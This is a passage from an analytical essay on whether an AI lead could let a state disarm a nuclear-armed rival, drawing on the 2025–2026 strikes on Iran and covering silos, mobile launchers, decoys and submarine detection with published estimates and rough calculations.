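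Early estimates of how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months, in a leaked assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, to about two years, according to other American officials. Later evidence pointed to severe damage to Iran's ability to enrich uranium. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports that the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, found that the attacks had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The institute also found that the attacks had left no identifiable route to weapons-grade output at the three sites. Iranian officials also said that the damage had stopped enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

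Both the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, and Western governments believe that most of the uranium Iran had enriched to as much as 60 percent uranium-235 survived the attacks, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026). The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this uranium before the attacks. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent uranium-235, so the stockpile would need further enrichment. It contained up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, and the agency counts 25 kilograms as enough for one weapon, so it could provide material for ten weapons.

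Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early, so uranium at 60 percent has already had more than 95 percent of the work it needs to reach weapons grade. By a rough calculation, 170 of Iran's more advanced centrifuges, less than 1 percent of the number the attacks knocked out, could finish enriching one weapon's worth in three to four weeks. Iran would still have to convert the product into metal and build a working bomb. But a small undetected workshop could replace much of what the attackers destroyed, as long as Iran could still get at the uranium.

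Nobody outside Iran can confirm where that uranium is. Diplomats have said Iran stored much of it in tunnels at Isfahan. *Cyprus Mail* says the complex apparently avoided destruction, while the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* calls it heavily damaged. Both may be right, since bombs can collapse tunnel entrances without destroying what is stored deeper inside. The institute also says Iran could rebuild its centrifuge program at Pickaxe Mountain, another tunnel complex.

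Iran may also have an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen. It declared a new plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

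### The war that began in February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, while American and Iranian officials were negotiating over the uranium. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the new war also damaged nuclear facilities. The attackers killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but the Islamic Republic remained in power. They attacked only eight months after the first campaign, which suggests they did not think it had settled the matter.

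A ceasefire began in April, and the United States blockaded Iran by sea. In June the two governments reached an interim agreement. The draft required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and offered temporary sanctions relief, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Vice President J.D. Vance said Iran had also agreed to let inspectors return (The Straits Times, *Vance hails 'good foundation' for Iran deal after direct talks*, 2026).

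The agreement didn't last. The two sides exchanged attacks in early July, and Trump told reporters that he thought the ceasefire was over. "If they had a nuclear weapon, they'd use it," he said, according to NPR's *At NATO summit in Turkey, Trump says he believes ceasefire with Iran* (2026). The interim deal expired in August, leaving a standoff in the Strait of Hormuz. No framework remains to restrain it, according to MacCammon's *The Iran peace deal expires* (2026).

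In November Trump said the United States had won the Iran war, while his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, reported no progress in the talks (Euronews, *Trump says US has 'won' Iran war*, 2026). By 4 December Trump had stopped seeking a deal but was keeping the blockade (Charles, *Trump Declares He's Done Chasing a Deal With Iran*, 2026). He has also threatened new strikes in 2027 if nuclear talks fail (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump threatens new Iran strikes in 2027 if nuclear talks fail*).

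Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. In the quarter before the IAEA board met in November 2026, they visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that Iran has not said what happened to the highly enriched uranium. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, but its account is useful for understanding the government's position. A state that expects more bombing has an obvious reason not to reveal what survived.

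### What intelligence and air power achieved

In these cases, attackers could reliably destroy large buildings they had already found. Israel did so in Iraq and Syria with a handful of aircraft. In Iran, American bombs severely damaged a plant under a mountain, a target few air forces could have attacked. None of the defenders could stop the aircraft.

Attackers did much worse against targets that they had not found or that the defender could move. American analysts misunderstood China's program in 1964, and the coalition missed most of Iraq's in 1991. Iran's uranium weighs less than half a tonne, so a few trucks could carry it. Israeli and American bombing has also made it harder to find. Inspectors regularly measured the stockpile before June 2025, but a year later the Institute for Science and International Security (2026) described a near-total loss of monitoring. Israeli and American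 spies may have learned things that their governments have not published.

An attacker with a large AI lead might be better at searching satellite images, intercepted messages and shipping records for such sites. It would still need some observable trace, and a few containers in a sealed tunnel may leave very little.

A strike on a nuclear program also leaves more room for error than a strike on an arsenal. If Israel missed a workshop in June 2025, it could return in February 2026, and delaying a program by even two years can make an attack worthwhile.

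### Has anyone tried to disarm a nuclear-armed state?

No state has ever tried to destroy the arsenal of a rival known to have deliverable nuclear weapons. Even when the United States was the only nuclear power, it did not attack the Soviet nuclear program. The closest cases were the Soviet threats against China in 1969 and the American threats against North Korea in 2017.

Two attacks come close to being attempts to disarm a nuclear-armed state. In February 1991 Iraq fired missiles toward Israel's reactor at Dimona and missed. A hit would have reduced Israel's ability to make plutonium but left it with the nuclear weapons it already had. In 2025 Ukraine used drones to attack Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, but it was trying to reduce conventional missile attacks on its cities and did not target Russia's silos, submarines or mobile launchers.

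Nuclear-armed states have had their weapons for a combined total of about 500 years, and none has suffered an attempt to disarm it. That record is too short to show by itself that the risk is negligible. For an event that has never happened in *n* trials, a common rule puts the upper limit on its probability at about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. Here the limit is about 0.6 percent per state per year. At that rate, the chance that at least one of nine states suffers an attempt over a decade would be about 40 percent. The true risk may be far lower, and the years are not independent trials.

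For most of those 500 years, no rival had much hope of destroying the arsenal, so the record is weak evidence of what a state would do if it could. The most informative cases are small, new arsenals facing much stronger enemies, such as China's in 1969 and North Korea's after 2006. Neither country was attacked, whereas Iraq, Syria and Iran were attacked when they had no nuclear weapons. That pattern fits the view that even a few warheads deter an attack. In North Korea's case, though, artillery may be a simpler explanation, because the United States had already decided against attacking in 1994, when artillery was the main danger.

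## Could AI find and destroy missiles on land?

An attacker using AI to disarm a rival would have to destroy its land-based missiles from a distance and within about an hour. The attacker knows where the silos are, but has to strike accurately enough to break them open before the missiles launch. A nuclear explosion a few kilometers away could wreck a mobile launcher, but the attacker has to find it first.

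### Accuracy and timing against silos

The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued since 2006 that better guidance makes silos much less safe. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), a Belfer Center summary of their research, estimates that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017.

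A standard formula shows how large that improvement is. Let *R* be the distance within which a warhead destroys the silo, and suppose half of all warheads land within a distance *c* of their target. A working warhead then destroys the silo with probability 1 − 0.5^((*R*/*c*)²). Raising that probability from 9 to 90 percent requires a missile about five times as accurate. Achieving the same increase with explosive power alone would require a warhead about 120 times as powerful, because *R* grows only with the cube root of explosive power. If an attacker aimed two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeded or failed independently, about 166 silos would survive at the 1985 rate of 9 percent and about two at the 2017 rate of 90 percent.

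Attackers once had trouble aiming several warheads at one silo, because the first explosion could destroy or deflect the next warhead. Planners call this fratricide. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, explains that Lieber and Press think accuracy solves the problem because an accurate warhead hits unless it fails in flight. The second warhead is then needed only if the first one failed, when there is no earlier explosion in its way.

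Accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller warheads. A nuclear weapon that explodes near the ground sucks up soil, which later falls as radioactive fallout. An accurate low-yield warhead can explode high enough to avoid most of this and still destroy the silo. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, expect such strikes to produce virtually no fallout and far fewer deaths than the millions a Cold War strike would have caused. Pimpale's estimate of tens of thousands of deaths depends on similar gains in accuracy. Both estimates fit remote silos better than mobile launchers on roads, which might take many more warheads with larger yields to destroy.

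Lieber and Press disagree with critics who say that conventional weapons are now accurate enough to destroy the missiles without a nuclear explosion. The 30,000-pound bombs that American aircraft dropped on Iran in 2025 explode with the power of three to five tons of TNT, compared with about 300 tons for the weakest American nuclear weapon. A conventional weapon has to hit a silo directly, and jamming, air defenses or bad weather could make it miss.

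Lieber and Press's main critics largely agree with them about silos. Glaser and Fetter (2016), who oppose an American attempt to gain the ability to disarm China, estimated a 55 to 95 percent chance that an American first strike would destroy all of the roughly 20 silo-based missiles China then had. The attack would have taken only ten submarine-launched missiles or 40 land-based ones. China has since built hundreds of silos, but *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates that no more than two or three of the missiles in them would survive, even if China loaded every silo in its new fields by 2035.

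These estimates assume the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads land. Pimpale thinks missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a launch. CSIS counts only three Chinese early-warning satellites and thinks China would make its silos useful for retaliation mainly by developing a mature system for launching under attack. Missiles are already accurate, so an AI lead would probably help more with delaying the warning or the launch order than with hitting the silos.

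### Finding launchers on the move

Glaser and Fetter considered China's DF-31A, a truck-mounted missile that can reach the American west coast. China had about 25 of them in 2015. If the United States had located every one while they were parked, it could have destroyed them with as few as 25 weapons. If they were moving along predictable roads, it would have needed 100 to 300 nuclear weapons, or four to twelve per launcher.

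Destroying a moving launcher takes many more warheads if it can drive in any direction than if it must stay on one road. Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher driving at 40 kilometers an hour, and warheads arrive 30 minutes later. By then the launcher could be up to 20 kilometers away. If it has to stay on one road but could have gone either way, the attacker must cover 40 kilometers of road. That would take seven warheads if each one wrecks launchers within three kilometers. If the launcher could drive in any direction, the attacker would have to cover about 1,260 square kilometers, which would take at least 45 warheads. Heavy intercontinental launchers mostly keep to paved roads, but a dense road network makes the problem more like the second case.

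The attacker's supply of warheads therefore also limits how many targets it can attack. CSIS assumes that the United States would hold half its deployed warheads in reserve against Russia, which would leave about 885 for China. Aiming two at each of China's 320 new silos would use 640. The remaining 245 could cover about 20 to 60 of China's roughly 130 intercontinental launchers, at four to twelve warheads per moving launcher. The United States could load more warheads from storage, but that takes time.

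A surprise attack in peacetime would avoid much of the search if the launchers were still in garrison, where Pimpale says Russia and China normally keep them. Glaser and Fetter agree about China, but say Russia routinely keeps some of its launchers in the field. They add that in a crisis special trains and trucks would have to carry China's separately stored warheads to the missiles, and that an attacker could watch for these vehicles or destroy the tunnels and bridges on their route.

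### What AI adds to the search

More frequent satellite images shrink the area that must be searched for a mobile launcher. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) reports that Planet's commercial constellation of 21 small satellites can photograph a given place six times a day on average, and that the company plans up to 30 times a day. A launcher moving at 40 kilometers an hour could drive 160 kilometers between evenly spaced images at six a day, and 32 kilometers at 30 a day. On open ground, the higher rate would cut the search area by a factor of 25.

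Satellites have also become much cheaper. Each of Planet's satellites weighs 110 kilograms and costs less than $5 million, while a French satellite from the late 1980s cost $200 million and took much blurrier images. Over roughly the same period, the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell from about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle to about $1,500 on a Falcon Heavy rocket.

Nobody could employ enough analysts to examine all these images within minutes, so sorting them is the most obvious job for AI. But launchers are so rare that even an accurate system could raise many false alarms. Suppose satellites photograph a million large vehicles, 50 of which are launchers, and an AI system recognizes 95 percent of the launchers but mistakes one in every 1,000 other vehicles for a launcher. It would correctly identify about 48 launchers and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

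If a second, independent sensor with the same error rates had to confirm each sighting, about one false alarm would remain, but the attacker would miss about five launchers. If the attacker accepted a sighting from either sensor, it would probably miss none, but it would have about 2,000 trucks to attack or rule out. Better AI lowers both error rates, and an attacker trying to destroy every launcher needs both to be extremely low.

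AI might also learn how launchers usually move. A DF-31A travels with command and other support vehicles, which makes its convoy distinctive. Analysts using commercial images have already found many probable launch sites by their turning loops. With enough data on past movements, software could estimate which roads a unit would use, rule out bridges too weak for it, and direct satellites to the remaining places. Radio signals could narrow the search further. Glaser and Fetter cite research by Austin Long and Brendan Green showing that the United States had some success locating Soviet mobile missiles by eavesdropping during the Cold War. China could reduce this danger by using land lines and very short transmissions.

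According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), American forces have already used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes in the war on Iran, where they struck more than 13,000 targets. This is good evidence that AI can help a military process targets on a very large scale, but weaker evidence that it can find vehicles whose crews are hiding them well.

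### How launchers hide

The defender can use several cheap measures, each with a weakness.

| Measure | How it helps | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Moving at night or under cloud | Ordinary cameras cannot see the launcher | Radar still can |
| Netting | Makes the vehicle harder to recognize | Cameras that use many wavelengths can distinguish netting from its surroundings |
| Mountain roads | Slopes block radar | Fewer roads to search |
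| Tunnels | Hide the launcher from satellites | Entrances are fixed targets |
| Decoys | Multiply the number of apparent launchers | Have to look and behave like real ones |
| Attacks on satellites | Create gaps in coverage | Large constellations can lose some satellites |

Decoys could exhaust an attacker's arsenal. If each of 50 launchers had nine convincing decoys, the attacker would have to target 500 vehicles. At four warheads for each moving vehicle, it would need 2,000 warheads, more than the United States has deployed.

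Radar satellites would be the best way to see through darkness and cloud, but they are expensive. Glaser and Fetter estimate that covering China's deployment areas would cost $100 billion or more. In *Hide and Seek* (2021), a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MacDonald simulated constellations and attacks and found that tracking launchers would take at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars. If AI made such systems ten times cheaper, as Pimpale forecasts, a superpower could easily afford one. But MacDonald also found that inexpensive or already available countermeasures could defeat the satellites, and a lower price would not solve that problem. In a later talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), he argued that other scholars had underestimated mobile missiles by assuming that their crews would operate them badly.

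Disabling satellites even briefly would help the defender, because a launcher could drive 80 kilometers during two hours without coverage. But Burdette (2025) argues that analysts focus too much on whether one satellite can survive and too little on whether the whole network can keep working. Hundreds of small satellites would be harder to blind than the few large ones the United States once relied on.

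Lieber and Press's case is more persuasive for a small country. They modeled how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads, but, as Ludvik points out, they concede in a footnote that the results don't apply directly to countries as large as Russia and China. Even North Korea is a difficult target. A CSIS study found that the country's missile bases nearly always include underground shelters for launchers, often in narrow mountain valleys. According to Live Science's *Satellite Images Reveal North Korea's Missile Program Is Very Much Alive*, in war the launcher trucks would scatter, fire from roadside clearings and drive to a second site to fire again.

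### Could AI help deception more than detection?

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, believes that AI will give an advantage to whichever side is better at confusing the other. He argues that deception takes few resources and, done well, can make even a very intelligent opponent act stupidly. The "fog-of-war machines" he describes would be automated planners that decide which decoys to move, which radio messages to fake and which real activities to disguise, so that the false picture stays consistent across an enemy's sensors.

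A better detector may not solve this problem. In a 2019 article for War on the Rocks, Geist and Marjory Blumenthal pointed out that software for spotting fakes needs examples of the real thing. A defender can add signs of forgery to its genuine radio traffic, so that the enemy's software learns the wrong way to tell real from fake. Sensors costing billions of dollars might then collect data that neither analysts nor AI could interpret.

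*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes how Chinese troops are already learning to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data into an opponent's AI. But training to deceive a system is much easier than knowing whether the deception has worked. RAND researchers found that attacks on image recognition are difficult outside the laboratory because the attacker needs to know a lot about the target system. They also found that combining different sensors further reduces the risk from such attacks. Simpler methods often worked better, so a tunnel or a sheet-metal decoy may be more useful to a missile crew than a pattern designed to confuse an algorithm.

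*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026) examines hiding versus finding as one of the four competitions. It recommends that the American military look for ways to use AI for deception, and that it have large numbers of weapons, decentralized command and resistance to cyberattack. This advice fits Geist's view, but he co-wrote the report, so it isn't independent support, and the analysis is preliminary. The report also concerns war in general, whereas a nuclear-armed state might need to hide only a few launchers, which is easier than hiding most of an army from a conventional attack.

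However, deception deters an attacker only if the attacker suspects that it is being fooled. An attacker that mistook 50 decoys for the real launchers might strike with confidence and suffer full retaliation. A defender may therefore want rivals to know that it has many decoys and tunnels, while keeping their locations and other details secret.

### From Iraq's Scuds to Iran's launchers

The 1991 Gulf War tested some of these arguments. Iraq had about 30 mobile launchers for its Scud missiles. The coalition controlled the air and flew about 1,000 sorties against the launchers over six weeks, but could not confirm that it had destroyed any. Iraq fired 88 missiles. Its crews shortened their preparations, avoided using their radios and placed decoys near the launch areas, as Glaser and Fetter recount.

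They also explain why the Scud hunt may make the task look harder than it would be against China. American intelligence had not mapped Iraq's hiding places before the war. A Scud launcher resembled an ordinary truck, while China's DF-31A missile weighs ten times as much as a Scud. American forces in Iraq sometimes found a launcher but could not locate it precisely enough to hit it with a conventional bomb. A nuclear weapon would not have needed such precision. But China is far larger than Iraq and has much better air defenses.

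Israel did better against Iran in June 2025. According to CSIS, Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's total. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu put the share at more than half, according to a Marine Corps University account. The exact number is uncertain, but the attacks seem to have had a real effect, since Iran fired 150 ballistic missiles in its first two waves and only tens in the next ones. This success wasn't due only to better sensors and software, because Israel had prepared for years, with agents inside Iran's military and strike drones smuggled into the country.

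In the larger campaign of 2026, five weeks of American and Israeli strikes left roughly half of Iran's launchers intact, according to an American intelligence assessment that Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN. That count may have included launchers that the strikes had buried but not destroyed. Politis' *Despite Heavy Strikes, Iran Retains Significant Military Capability* attributes the survival of much of the arsenal partly to tunnels Iran had dug over decades. By early May, Iran had regained access to most of its missile sites, launchers and underground facilities, including 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, according to Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026).

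A nuclear attacker would not need to destroy a launcher it had trapped underground if it could keep the launcher there until the war ended. To do so, it would have to watch the entrances and bomb them again whenever crews tried to dig the launcher out. Nuclear weapons would also have destroyed many of the launchers and shelters that conventional bombs only damaged in Iran. Iran's experience is therefore a poor guide to how many launchers would survive a nuclear strike on known locations. It is much better evidence about how well an attacker can find launchers. Two of the world's most capable air forces, using AI and flying over a country with weak air defenses, did not find and destroy all the launchers in five weeks.

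### How many launchers would survive?

Suppose a state has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. On average, 2.5 launchers survive. If each attack succeeds or fails independently, the chance that none survives is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. For an even chance of destroying all 50, the attacker would need a success rate of 98.6 percent per launcher. With 130 launchers, about as many as China has for intercontinental missiles, a 95 percent success rate would leave 6.5 on average, and the chance that none survived would be about 0.1 percent.

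Even 95 percent would be hard to achieve. The attacker has to find each launcher, track it until the attack, deliver a working warhead and explode it close enough to destroy the launcher. If those four steps were equally reliable and independent, each would have to succeed almost 99 percent of the time.

Whether two or three surviving launchers are enough to deter depends on what they carry and whether they can fire. Glaser and Fetter estimate that one 200-kiloton warhead on the center of each of the ten largest American cities would effectively end economic activity in metropolitan areas that produce over a third of the country's output. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modeled Soviet and American attacks on China between 1984 and 2010 and found that China could never be sure of retaliating. He concluded that China considers its deterrent effective even when retaliation is very uncertain.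 CSIS used Wu's model to estimate that a larger Chinese force on high alert in the 2030s might have at most 22 mobile launchers left, with fewer than 30 working warheads. CSIS calls this a weak result for such a large buildup, but those warheads could still devastate more cities than any American president is likely to risk.

The 8 percent figure depends on the attacks being independent, and they would not be. If one AI system analyzed every image, a type of decoy that fooled it at one site could fool it at every site. The attacker might also have missed an entire tunnel network, or every warhead of one type might have the same fault.

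Correlated errors can make both complete success and large failure more likely. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the attacker's methods work as intended and destroy 99 percent of launchers, and a 10 percent chance that they share a hidden flaw and destroy only 59 percent. On average, the attack still destroys 95 percent of launchers and leaves 2.5. But the chance that none survives rises from 8 percent to about 54 percent, and there is a 10 percent chance that about 20 survive.

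The attacker therefore cannot judge its chances from an average success rate alone. It also has to know how likely a shared flaw is, and successful tests may not reveal one. It could practice tracking a rival's launchers every day in peacetime and measure how often it lost them, but the rival could save its best tunnels, decoys and routes for a real crisis.

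## Could AI find submarines at sea?

A missile submarine on patrol is a harder target than a launcher on a mountain road, even though it may be 170 meters long and 13 meters wide. An attacker that found all but one submarine could still face ruinous retaliation.

### Why a submerged submarine is hard to find

American submarines can patrol tens of millions of square kilometers of the Atlantic and Pacific. Seawater blocks radar, and even the light that penetrates best fades within a few hundred meters. Low-frequency sound travels much farther, but it bends as the water's temperature changes, scatters off the seabed, and mixes with noise from waves and ships. Stefanick (2025) reports in *Undersea nuclear forces* that background noise in the deep South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer.

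Engineers have also made submarines very quiet. They isolate the machinery from the hull, reduce propeller noise and add coatings that absorb sonar pulses. Nuclear submarines now detect each other so poorly that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French one did in the Atlantic in 2009.

### Finding, following and destroying

Detecting a submarine once is much easier than following it for weeks, but a disarming strike requires knowing where every submarine is at the same moment.

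A search for a moving submarine is never certain to succeed, because the submarine may move into water the hunter has already checked. If sweeping the whole area once takes time *T*, the chance of finding the submarine by time *t* is about 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*). Reaching a 95 percent chance takes about three times as long as a single sweep, and reaching 99 percent takes more than four times as long.

Stefanick applies this to ten American attack submarines, about a fifth of the fleet, hunting five Russian or Chinese missile submarines. Each target patrols a known area of 600,000 square kilometers, and each hunter moves at 10 kilometers an hour and detects anything within 10 kilometers. Two hunters would need about 63 days to sweep one area and about 180 days for a 95 percent chance of finding the submarine in it. The chance of finding all five is about 10 percent after 60 days and 77 percent after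 about 180. The assumptions favor the hunters, who face no false alarms or attacks.

A detection also goes out of date quickly. Pimpale writes that a one-megaton nuclear depth charge can destroy a submarine within 2.25 miles, or about 3.6 kilometers. An hour after detection, a submarine moving at 10 kilometers an hour could be anywhere in an area of 314 square kilometers. The attacker would need at least eight of these weapons to cover that area, and about 275 after six hours.

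The attacker can avoid searching the ocean for submarines by following them as they leave port. Pimpale points out that in a surprise peacetime attack, most of the fleet would be in port, so the attacker would have to locate only a handful at sea.

### Listening with sonar

Passive sonar detects a submarine by the noise it makes. It is covert, but a single sensor usually gives only the direction of the sound. Jingyi Wang and colleagues (2021), whose estimates Stefanick reproduces, modeled how well American equipment could detect Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, between Taiwan and Japan's main islands. A large seabed array listening for particular tones could detect a slow submarine at 30 to 63 kilometers, while an array towed behind a ship could detect it at only one to six. The strait is about 250 kilometers wide, so two to five seabed arrays might span it in those conditions,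 but covering an ocean would take thousands.

Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. Pimpale puts the range of the best low-frequency systems at roughly 50 to 100 kilometers. But a submarine can usually hear the pulse from far beyond the sonar's detection range, which gives it time to leave.

AI can help separate a submarine's faint signal from background noise. In August 2026, Naval Today's *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* reported that the Navy had used a large Pacific exercise to demonstrate sonar software that crews can quickly retrain. Peck's *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (2026) describes the same test. Quick retraining matters because sound travels differently in different seas, so software that works in one may fail in another.

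Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI processing of passive sonar offered a real improvement in detection, which he calls evolutionary. Software cannot recover a signal that noise has destroyed. If a very faint, noise-like sound becomes half as strong, detecting it takes about four times as long, and the submarine has moved by then. According to Stefanick, published neural-network detectors still get worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise.

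Ocean warming is also making submarines harder to detect. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) modeled underwater sound in a warming climate and found that detection ranges are shrinking in most of the areas studied.

### Looking from space

Satellites could search for a submarine even if no one knows roughly where it is, which makes them the most serious potential threat to the American fleet. One method uses synthetic aperture radar, which combines many radar echoes into a detailed image. The radar cannot detect the submarine itself, but it may detect slight changes in the sea surface where the submarine's wake has risen.

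Pimpale proposes a large constellation of such satellites and notes that the United States plans to launch its first in 2028. The physical effect is real, but Peng Liu and Ya-Qiu Jin (2017), whom Stefanick quotes, found in simulations that the chance of detection falls dramatically when the submarine is slow or deep or the wind is strong. Missile submarines on patrol normally move slowly and stay deep, so a radar satellite is more likely to find an attack submarine moving fast through shallow water than a missile submarine on patrol.

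Lidar, which measures reflected laser light, could detect a stationary submarine. It is usually said to reach a depth of 200 meters, and Pimpale says China is developing a system that could reach 500. CSIS's *Non-Acoustic Submarine Detection* traces the 200-meter figure to a US Navy program that looks for mines with a laser on a helicopter. Detecting a submarine from a satellite hundreds of kilometers up is much harder. American missile submarines can also dive below 240 meters.

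Clouds block the laser, and they cover the Taiwan Strait 50 to nearly 80 percent of the time. Pimpale replies that an attacker can wait for a clear day. But the attacker would need clear skies and clear water above every submarine at once.

Stefanick estimates that a satellite passing over a submarine would need to fire about 2,000 laser pulses a second, with about two kilowatts of laser power, to hit it with three pulses. Each pass would search only one line across the ocean. By a rough calculation, about 7,000 such satellites, spread evenly around the Earth, could sweep 10 million square kilometers once a day. An AI lead might make such a fleet affordable, but a submarine could travel 240 kilometers between sweeps.

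### Magnetic and quantum sensors

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling a sensor's range means making it eight times as sensitive. Conventional sensors can detect a submarine up to about one kilometer away. Warrior Maven's *Could This Technology Make Stealth Submarines Obsolete?* traces a widely repeated range of six kilometers to researchers' estimates for a Chinese device with superconducting sensors. Detection at six kilometers would take about 216 times the sensitivity needed at one kilometer.

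If the six-kilometer claim held up at sea, it would matter in a confined patrol area. A drone aircraft flying at 200 kilometers an hour would sweep 2,400 square kilometers an hour, so 25 of them could cover one of Stefanick's patrol areas in ten hours. But they would have to fly low over water that the defender's fighters and missiles protect.

Chinese researchers have since tested quantum sensors on drones. BGR's *A New Quantum Breakthrough Could End Submarine Stealth For Good* explains that the design addresses blind spots in places such as the South China Sea, where the Earth's magnetic field runs nearly parallel to the surface. 19FortyFive describes this design, and another Chinese proposal to detect the magnetic traces of wakes, as emerging and unproven. A more sensitive instrument also picks up more magnetic noise from the environment. *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging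 Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, a bachelor's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concludes that such sensors are unlikely to destabilize deterrence, partly because of this noise.

Pimpale also considers detecting the neutrinos that a submarine's reactor emits. These particles pass through almost anything, so shielding cannot stop them, but detectors also catch very few of them. He takes some hope from a recent experiment that detected reactor neutrinos with a target weighing only three kilograms. That detector stood about 20 meters from a commercial power reactor. At 10 kilometers, the flow of neutrinos from the same reactor would be 250,000 times weaker, and a submarine's reactor is much smaller.

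### Underwater drones

Satellites might briefly detect a submarine, but Pimpale thinks only underwater drones could track it consistently. He expects AI to solve the drones' main problem, which is operating for long periods without human help.

Energy and communication may be harder problems to solve than autonomy. Stefanick cites a Chinese calculation that a large drone with an improved power source could travel about 2,780 kilometers at 9.3 kilometers an hour, which would take only 12 days. Missile submarines stay at sea for months, so a drone running low on power would have to hand over the pursuit to another drone within communication range. With a range of 10 kilometers, which he considers generous, covering 10 million square kilometers would take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair. AI could make each drone cheaper, but using a louder signal to extend communication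 range would still alert the submarine's crew that they were being followed.

Existing drone programs have moved slowly. *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Boeing's very large Orca drone is about five years late and that Manta Ray, another American design, may not be operational for a decade.

Drones could do much more near a naval base, where the submarines' route is known in advance. They could wait outside the base, follow a departing submarine for a short distance, or map the defender's sensors so that the attacker's crewed submarines could avoid them.

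### Which fleets are most exposed?

The American fleet is the hardest to find. Its submarines are probably the quietest in the world, and its ports give direct access to two oceans. Britain and France have quiet submarines too, but each may have only one at sea, so an attacker that followed one submarine from its base could threaten that country's whole patrolling force.

Geography can expose a submarine fleet, as it did the Soviet Union's. In the 1960s and 1970s, Soviet submarines carried short-range missiles, and many had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach their targets. The United States listened there with seabed microphones, then used aircraft and submarines to locate each contact more precisely. Longer-range missiles later let the Soviet submarines stay near home, but the United States still followed many of them. A commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled that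 in the mid-1980s "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

That is the best evidence that a navy can locate most of a major rival's missile submarines. That success depended on a large advantage in quietness, which Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain. In 2021 an American general described Russia's newest cruise-missile submarines as nearly as quiet as American ones, and Russia's newest ballistic-missile submarines may be almost as quiet. The ballistic-missile submarines patrol mainly in the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk.

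China's submarines are probably noisier, though the evidence conflicts. American naval intelligence judged in 2009 that the Jin class was easier to detect than Russia's older Akula class, while Chinese sources compared it with the American Los Angeles class. In 2018 a retired American intelligence officer told Congress that the Navy could not be highly certain of finding China's submarines once a crisis had begun. To reach the open Pacific, they must pass through straits where the United States and Japan have sensors. China is improving quickly, and *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026) calls its undersea buildup arguably the most consequential since the Cold War.

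Much less is public about India's fleet. Its first missile submarine, Arihant, entered service with missiles that fly only about 700 kilometers, so it would have to patrol near an enemy's coast. A newer missile with a range of about 3,500 kilometers lets Indian submarines stay farther away, in the Bay of Bengal. How quiet the submarines are is uncertain.

North Korea's submarine force is the most exposed. Its existing missile submarines run on diesel engines and batteries. They can be quiet on batteries, but must come near the surface to take in air when they recharge. They are also few, slow and close to the South Korean, Japanese and American navies. North Korea has also shown a nuclear-powered submarine under construction. An attacker might be able to follow this fleet without much help from AI, but would still have to deal with North Korea's missiles on land.

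### How defenders protect submarines

Russia and China keep many of their missile submarines in protected coastal areas called bastions, where aircraft, warships and attack submarines can threaten any hunter. Each country's bastions cover about three million square kilometers. The defender can use loud active sonar there, lay mines it controls remotely, and connect seabed sensors to shore by cable. These waters may also be shallow. The Yellow Sea, for example, is at most 140 meters deep. Shallow water makes wakes easier to see, but it also scrambles sound and makes passive sonar less reliable.

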